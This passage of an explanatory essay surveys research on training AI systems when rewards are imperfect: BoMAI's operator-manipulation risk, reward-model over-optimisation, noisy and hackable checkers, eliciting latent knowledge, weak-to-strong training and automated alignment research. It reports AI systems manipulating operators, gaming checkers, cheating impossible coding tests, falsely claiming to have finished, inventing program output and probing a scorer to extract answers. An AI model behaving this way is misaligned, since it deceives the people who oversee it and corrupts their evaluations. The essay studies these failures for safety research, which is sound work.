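Suppose there are 20 equally likely ways to manipulate the operator, and one of them is catastrophic. If people abandon the design after the first manipulation, the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If they block each method as they discover it and try again, the risk reaches 50 per cent by the tenth attempt. If every method earns more reward than honest work, they are certain to encounter the catastrophic one before they get an honest answer.

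The same reasoning applies to manipulation that nobody notices. People can block only the methods they catch, so after each round of patching, they would miss a larger share of the methods that remain. An operator manipulated by one of those methods is satisfied afterward, so nobody sees a reason to keep patching.

Cohen replied that the agent has no incentive to cause harm in the outside world. He assumed by default that something as surprising as human extinction doesn't happen unless some process is optimising for it. An operator might come out devoted to BoMAI, but most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world, and BoMAI would have no incentive to teach them how.

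Dai was more worried that the operator would spread bad ideas that kept humanity from ever solving important moral and philosophical problems. Cohen suggested using history to judge how surprising this would be. He doubted that even Christianity had spread far enough, or done enough damage of this kind, to count as an example, and he hoped other people would give their views.

Cohen's answer is somewhat convincing for catastrophes outside the room, because the agent would cause them only by accident. It doesn't apply to falsehoods the operator fails to notice, since the agent earns reward for those directly.

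### Over-optimisation and fresh judgements

Developers of language models run a similar loop when they train with a proxy reward. The proxy replaces the operator in the room, and people's judgements replace the laboratory. The agent trains against the proxy for a while, people judge a sample of its new answers, and the developers retrain the proxy on those judgements before training continues.

They do this because of over-optimisation. A proxy learns from answers the agent gave before training. As training changes the agent's answers, the proxy has to score answers less and less like those it learned from. If the longer answers in the original comparisons were usually better, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

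Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used 100,000 of its comparisons between answers to train and check smaller proxy models.

In one set of experiments, the agent wrote n answers to each prompt and the researchers kept the one that the proxy scored highest. The gold score of the chosen answers closely followed the formula

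R = d(α − βd).

The variable d measures how far the selection has moved from the agent's original habits. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. When d reaches 5, the true quality is back to its starting level. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

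Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly improved on chance. Gao and colleagues also estimated that if a developer divides the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy for each, the final gold score would rise by βd log k. Sixteen rounds would therefore bring only twice the benefit of four. They had not tested the assumptions behind this estimate.

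In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a small language model, again using a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the true score fell below zero when training continued for long enough, but by the fourth it stayed positive even with training that long. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained at the end despite everything the researchers tried.

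Two of their findings apply to Cohen's loop. The proxy did best when it trained on the judgements from every round, not just the latest, so it is useful to keep a record of old failures. It was also safest to restart the agent from its original state each time, because agents that had already over-optimised were hard to repair, even with a better proxy.

More judgements bring rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model training as the selection of one answer from many whose true quality varies at random. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the agent may move from its starting point (the d² of the earlier formula), the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

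√min(log M, K).

Raising K well above log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the improvement requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M, the number of comparisons, to the fourth power. A developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, all from a large reward model.

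The proof assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without any information about their quality. Fresh judgements break this assumption, because earlier judgements have influenced which answers the agent now gives. Repeated rounds might therefore do better than the formula allows, though Aouad and colleagues don't study them.

In all three studies, the source of the labels could not be wrong, because its score defined quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real training has a second cause of over-optimisation, the difference between what people label as good and what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More labels of the same kind wouldn't have corrected this, because the people giving them would have seen the hand from the same angle.

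### Written feedback on stories and research plans

Comparisons also contain very little information, since each one shows only which of two answers is better. An expert who explains what is wrong with an answer might teach a proxy much more. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this on two tasks that have no answer key.

In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for an AI alignment project and planned the best first experiment that a researcher could finish in about a week. The proposals came from two training programmes for alignment researchers. Stronger models acted as the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each answer and scored it out of 100.

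To see how much the models could improve, Ye and Benton first trained both directly on the expert's scores, of which they used on the order of 100,000. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. They call this rise the performance gap and judge each cheaper method by how much of the gap it recovers.

The cheapest method used no expert labels for training. Its proxy was another copy of the model being trained, with the same grading instructions as the expert. It recovered 8 per cent of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39 per cent for plans (about 7 points). Even these figures are favourable, because the researchers had the expert check the agent every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before its score began to fall. A developer without an expert would not have known which version to keep.

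The researchers then corrected the proxy repeatedly. In the basic procedure, they trained the agent against the proxy until the expert's score started to fall, then collected fresh critiques and scores for the agent's current answers, updated the proxy and resumed training. They updated the proxy either by rewriting its instructions or by fine-tuning it, which means training it on the expert's critiques. The fine-tuned proxies held up better, so the researchers simply updated them every few hundred steps.

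| How the researchers corrected the proxy | Stories: share of the gap recovered | Research plans: share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| By changing its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert labels | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

The label savings are relative to training directly on the expert's scores. For research plans, giving the proxy new instructions worked no better than leaving it unchanged. New instructions helped with stories, but nearly all the benefit came in the first round, and most of the expert labels were used to choose between instructions and watch for over-optimisation.

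Fine-tuning worked much better, and the written critiques were essential. When the researchers trained a story proxy on the expert's scores alone, even with as much data as their largest budget allowed, the agent over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. A proxy trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

Another test gives the best evidence that judgements need to be fresh. Ye and Benton used each of the fine-tuned proxies from successive rounds to train a new story-writer from scratch. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the untrained model, but after a few hundred steps of training, the later proxies agreed with the expert more than the earlier ones. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap, while the first-round proxy, which had been fine-tuned only on stories from the untrained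 model, did not. A proxy therefore needs examples of the mistakes that training produces, and developers can't measure the benefit of those examples on the agent's original answers.

These experiments are small, with only one or two training runs per method. Ye and Benton limit their claims to tasks that experts can judge well but don't have time to judge often. For research plans, fine-tuning on the smaller of their two budgets began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 in each round. At half an hour each, the first 3,000 would take a person 1,500 hours before the agent's training began. Human experts would also get tired and disagree with one another, whereas the main inconsistency in the story experiment was that the expert model's scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points.

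The expert model is a stand-in whose score defines success, so a story that exploited a flaw in its scoring would count as an improvement. The method helps a proxy imitate the expert model, including its mistakes, and the experiment can't show how often the expert model was wrong. When Ye and Benton trained the agent directly on the expert model's scores for too long, its answers became repetitive, and they had to choose by hand when to stop.

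Nobody carried out the experiments in Haiku's plans either. The expert model judged the plans by reading them, as the cancer researcher does before leaving the room. If each plan took a week to try out, one person would need nearly 58 years for the first 3,000. A developer could instead run a few dozen of the highest-scoring plans and show the expert the results before the next round of reviews. This would combine the proxy with Cohen's loop, but Ye and Benton did not test it.

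## Learning tasks that were never rewarded

Developers can reward only a small part of what people will ask an agent to do. A language model trained on arithmetic, short proofs and summaries will still answer when a user asks whether an untested drug will work, and its answer will depend on what it learned from those tasks. It may have learned to say what the people who rewarded it would believe, or it may have learned to give its best estimate of the truth, in which case nobody needed to reward it for judging drugs.

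BoMAI would do the second, since it displays whatever text it predicts the operator will reward most. If it answered a thousand checkable questions truthfully, it did so only because the truth scored best. But nobody builds language models to calculate their reward this way. Training strengthens some of their habits, and a habit of answering truthfully could carry over to questions that nobody can check.

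### Two policies with equal reward

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the rewards don't determine which habit a model learns. In its example, an AI operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any planned sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if it shows the diamond still there at the end.

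Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent such a change somewhere in its computation to predict what the camera would show afterwards. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses that computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

People can't train the reporter on the complicated plans, because they don't know the right answers. Instead, they have a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and train the reporter on people's answers about those cases. Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal representation and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list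 of actions. If the diamond is gone but a better AI has tampered with the camera so well that nobody can tell, the translator says the diamond is gone and the simulator says it is still there.

Suppose the training set has 10,000 questions and people answer all of them correctly. The simulator and the translator then both match every answer, so training favours neither. But suppose people get 50 questions wrong because a reflection in the glass fools them. The simulator predicts these mistakes and scores 10,000, while the translator scores 9,950. If the 50 mistakes are slips of the finger instead, neither reporter can predict them, and both score about 9,950. So predictable mistakes favour the simulator, and removing them makes the two reporters tie but doesn't give the translator an advantage.

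Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They think it plausible at first sight that training would find the translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the most natural way to answer might be to report it. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. Their argument shows only that equal rewards can't guarantee an honest reporter, not that training usually produces a dishonest one.

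Developers might try to distinguish a human simulator from an honest translator by looking for signs that a reporter is simulating people. One group of proposals added tasks that required predicting human answers, on the assumption that a human simulator would be useful for them. According to *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the original report, a simulator could escape detection by simulating people when answering the reporter's questions but doing badly on the extra tasks. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, even this disguised simulator could be simpler than the honest translator, so a preference for simple reporters would not help. Lie detectors don't avoid the problem either, because developers have to train them on statements they already know to be true or false.

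### Random and systematic error

An operator who makes mistakes can still teach an agent to answer truthfully if the mistakes are random. Suppose each verdict is wrong with probability p, whatever the question and answer. A true answer then earns an average of 1 − p and a false one earns p, so the difference is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

When p is 0.3, the difference is 0.4 instead of 1. True answers still earn more as long as p is below 0.5.

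These errors mean that training needs roughly six times as many samples. An agent that is right half the time receives a reward of 1 half the time, with or without the errors, so its rewards vary as much as before. But the difference in average reward between true and false answers is only 0.4 of its former size. The number of samples needed to detect a difference is proportional to one over the square of its size, and 1/0.4² is 6.25.

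If the operator accepts a share a of false answers and rejects a share b of true ones, the difference is 1 − a − b. Developers who know both rates can restore it to 1 by replacing each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.14, so the average reward is 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this correction by adding errors at those rates to an automatic checker. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the corrected training did better than uncorrected training and stayed close to training with a perfect checker.

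No such correction exists for an operator who holds a false belief. Suppose they judge 95 per cent of questions perfectly but, because of the belief, always get the other 5 per cent backwards. That error rate is far below the 30 per cent in the first example. But on the affected questions the false answer earns 1 and the true one earns 0, so more samples make the agent more likely to repeat the belief.

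This happens only if the agent can tell those questions from the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and model judges, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of a model's training questions. The model's score on a standard mathematics test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were right. Wrong answers always earned more than right ones on the reversed questions. But the researchers reversed the rewards at random, so nothing in a question indicated that its reward was reversed, and the model could learn only what earned reward on average. When the researchers reversed half of the rewards, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

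The formula predicts a model's final performance poorly. Reversing the rewards on only 30 per cent of questions made a Llama model collapse. In other experiments, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of this to the training setup. If training stops after a fixed time, or a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, the model never makes up for the delay. Accepting wrong answers also did more damage than rejecting right ones, even when 1 − a − b was the same.

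Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they had a perfect checker, and introduced one kind of error at a time.

| Error in the checker | What the model learned | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | To do the sums | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
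| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | To avoid the format and do the sums | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | To give approximate answers | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To begin with the word, then mostly reason correctly | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write code and invent its output | Fell to almost zero |

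Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6 per cent with the "python" error, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. The harm came from a way of answering that the model picked up along with the word, not from the word itself. The model wrote a program and then made up a result instead of calculating one.

The share of wrong verdicts at the start didn't predict whether the model would stop improving or get worse. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker that accepted wrong answers both above and below the right one could merely stop progress, while a checker that made fewer errors, all on one side, could make accuracy collapse. Presumably the one-sided errors gave the model an incentive to shift its answers away from the right number.

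Systematic errors do less damage when the model doesn't find a way to use them. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which incomplete software tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on better tests. The errors did not grow over 800 training steps. In another study, a model used as a judge tended to approve anything that opened like reasoning, and 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Nearly all these experiments used models from one family, Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical, so it is unclear how often other models would find such errors.

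Even without any training, more attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a 2024 result about models that keep writing programs until one passes the tests. If one attempt in ten is correct and another one in ten is wrong but still passes, half of the passing programs will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

### Reward on only some episodes

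If developers can't judge every episode, they could judge some and let the agent learn from the rest without a reward. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, proposed in 2016, the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but has to do well in all of them. For example, a cleaning robot that is occasionally inspected thoroughly might learn that visible dirt predicts a bad result, and use that as a guide the rest of the time. It would also have a reason not to hide dirt under the rug, because that would make the guide useless.

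How developers choose which episodes to reward matters a lot. If they chose at random, they would catch some of the agent's cheating, so training could discourage it. But if they reward only the tasks they find easy to judge, and the agent cheats only on the others, they will see no cheating. An agent that answers truthfully and one that answers as the operator would judge can earn the same reward only because people leave out the tasks on which the two would differ.

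A recent version lets a language model reward itself on the unlabelled problems. It answers each problem several times, takes its most common answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches. In one experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, only 37 per cent of the most common answers were right at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. A reward can be correct even when the most common answer is wrong. If the true answer is 9 and the most common answer is 7, an attempt that says 4 correctly receives nothing. The method raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent.

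On larger training sets, every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 steps, while the reward the model gave itself kept rising. The errors were systematic, since each was an answer the model already tended to give.

Adding a few true labels helped. In one study, labelling 20 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random, perhaps because random labels went mostly to problems the model already had right. In another study, requiring a Lean proof of the most common answer gave about the same final accuracy as training on the real answers (35.4 and 35.6 per cent). Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic models needed more correct feedback. A correct verdict at every tenth step turned an early stop into a delay,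 but preventing a collapse took one at every second step. Even then, Gupta and Joshi note, the model kept producing the rewarded word.

In all these experiments, the researchers could have obtained a true label for any problem. They have no labels to distribute among tasks that nobody can judge.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Developers can instead train a model on easy problems in a subject and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both tested this in 2024 and found that a good deal of the skill did carry over. But their tests needed hard problems with known answers. A model that gives the right answer to a hard mathematics problem might be answering truthfully, or it might be giving the answer a competent marker would accept. Both policies produce the same answer, so the test can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires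 questions that the person who gave the rewards would have got wrong and someone else can answer correctly.

Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2023, creates such questions by using a small model in place of the human. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments he had worked on there, describes the design. The researchers train a weak model on the true answers to half of the data and have it label the other half, mistakes included. They then train a strong model on those labels and compare it with one trained on the true answers. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered,

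(student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on the truth − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and a model trained on correct labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and that model. A student that copies its teacher perfectly, as a human simulator would, also scores 60 and recovers none of the gap.

On a range of language tasks, students did better than their teachers, and larger students did better still, even when training the student took about 10,000 times as much computing as training its teacher. But students hardly improved on their teachers at predicting which responses people prefer. Leike said he cared much more about this task because developers use such predictions as rewards. He took the result as some evidence that training on human feedback will not scale to models that know more than their evaluators, but cautioned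 that people may make different mistakes than small models do.

Later work found that the method is fragile. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report that the student often ends up worse than its weak teachers when the data change between training and testing. They propose having the student learn from several teachers and learn during training how much weight to give each. This did more than 30 per cent better than other methods on the changed data. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still do worse than models trained on true answers, and that confidently wrong labels can disrupt a student's learning entirely when the data change. It proposes using the weak teacher's internal state to decide which of its labels to trust.

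The best result so far came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand and recovered 23 per cent of the gap in predicting which chat responses people prefer. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. After five days and about $18,000 of computing, the agents had recovered 97 per cent. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code, although another method that worked on mathematics failed on code.

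These agents had help that an operator facing an impossible question would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the true answers. Their final method trained a student on weak labels, but they had used much better labels to find it. They also used the score in unintended ways. On some test questions, an agent changed a single prediction to see whether the score rose, which revealed the right answer. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they hadn't drawn out enough of the model's knowledge.

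In another experiment from Leike's talk, the results with a small model did carry over to people. OpenAI trained one model to solve school mathematics problems correctly, another to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small model to tell the two apart. As training continued, people with 45 seconds per solution also became better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, though nobody had rewarded the models for being clear to people. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, people became worse at judging the solutions. Becoming clearer also meant that the model solved fewer problems than it could have.

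### From automatic checkers to open-ended tasks

Automatic checkers cover much of mathematics and programming, so some developers hope that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will also improve performance on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Skills do carry over between checkable subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning, and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each on the other three. This minimum exceeded the original model's accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations. Training on mathematics helped most, with a gain of 25.9 points on general reasoning, while training on database queries left the minimum for mathematics 4 points below the original. All four subjects had answer keys, so these results don't show whether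 skills also carry over to tasks without them.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training carries over to tasks that were never rewarded. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. One copy trained on mathematics problems, with answers scored by an automatic checker. Another trained on ordinary conversation prompts, with answers scored by a reward model trained on human preferences.

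| | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Conversation with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training with the checker therefore achieved about 45 per cent of the possible improvement on one conversation test and 71 per cent on the other, taking the reward model's result as the limit. More checkable questions did not help much. A model trained on 46 times as many, from several subjects, scored 30.3 on the first conversation test. In the other direction, the model trained on conversation did almost as well at mathematics and programming as the one trained on mathematics.

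A language model judged the conversations by which answers it preferred, with no check on whether the answers were true. Its scores show that training with a checker makes a model's open-ended answers more appealing, but they can't show whether it makes them more truthful, which is harder to determine from the outside.

Improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other families of models improved little or got worse. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something else, but researchers still disagree about what. The Qwen model may have memorised part of the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems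 after seeing the first 60 per cent of their text. Or training may have strengthened a useful habit the model already had.

Habits from training can also lead to bad behaviour on tasks the model can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own evaluations of two models from 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Both developers had trained their models on very large numbers of tasks with honest solutions, but that alone did not teach the models to admit failure when a task had no such solution.

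Language models write well, even though no program can check an essay. Supporters of wider training take this as a sign that skills will spread from checkable tasks to all other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues think direct training explains the good writing better. People can judge an essay reliably even if they can't say exactly what makes it good, so developers have been able to reward good writing.

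### Judgements that have to be right first time

In most fields, people can tolerate finding out late that an agent's skill didn't carry over. Physicists in the nineteenth century, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, and gave the idea up after experiments and a better theory. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, May 2026) argues that alignment research doesn't allow such late correction.

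They consider a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making AI systems safe. Each generation would help assess the next, and people would deploy the new generation if the assessment showed a low enough risk that it was secretly pursuing its own aims. If the assessment underestimates this risk, a dangerous system may be in use before anyone finds the mistake. Cohen's cancer researcher could learn from a failed proposal and go back into the room, but the first failure under this plan could be catastrophic.

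The assessment also depends on judgements that people tend to get systematically wrong, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more capable one. If developers train agents on people's approval of these judgements, the agents will learn to make the mistakes that people approve of. Bowkis and colleagues stress that this could happen even if no agent wanted to deceive anyone.

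The remaining options are better oversight, such as an improved form of debate, and training on an easier task in the hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task a training proxy, which is different from a proxy reward, an easier way of scoring the original task. Suppose the developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known.

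Developers could trust such a proxy if doing well at it reliably indicated doing well at the true task, and if both this link and the agent's performance held up when the agent moved from training to real work. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move, because developers can keep training an agent while it works. The harder problem is establishing the link between the proxy and the true task. If a dishonest model can pass the existing tests, an agent that predicts their results perfectly will predict that the model passes. The agent can then design another test that the dishonest model also passes, and its training will not have revealed the problem.

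To check the link, the developers would have to measure how well the agent does the true task, and they used the proxy to avoid doing that. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could develop a theory of how skills carry over that is good enough to predict the result without measuring it, or find a form of oversight that can judge the true task. This oversight could be slow and expensive, because developers would need it only to confirm that the training had worked, not to supply every reward.

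The best reply draws on arguments that Leike made two years before the paper appeared. He thinks it is easier to evaluate AI safety research than to do it, and that the first automated researcher needs to be only slightly better than people and trustworthy enough for its work to be useful. It could then help to make its successor more trustworthy. On this view, each step would be small and people could examine it with the help of the previous automated researcher, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on any single judgement.

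People can also test whether an agent learned to be truthful or merely to agree with its judges. They can insert a serious flaw that the judges would miss into a sound piece of research, and see whether the agent reports it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that the model hasn't seen, or having non-experts supervise an agent on questions that experts can settle. A human simulator would fail such tests whenever its judges would have been fooled. If an agent passed many of them in subjects it had never been trained on, that would be real evidence, though not proof, that it had learned to tell the truth. Engineers also rely on evidence short of proof for aircraft and bridges.

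Researchers can only test an agent on questions that someone can already answer. Leike warned that inserted flaws may not resemble natural ones and that eventually no experts will know better than the judges. OpenAI had already used bugs inserted by people to train a model to criticise code. The model became much better at finding inserted bugs, but when people used it to judge programs with natural mistakes, their accuracy rose too little to rule out chance. An agent could pass every test that researchers know how to set and still be wrong about a question they can't answer. Someone would have to decide how far the test results apply to that question, and Bowkis and colleagues count this among the judgements that people are likely to get wrong.
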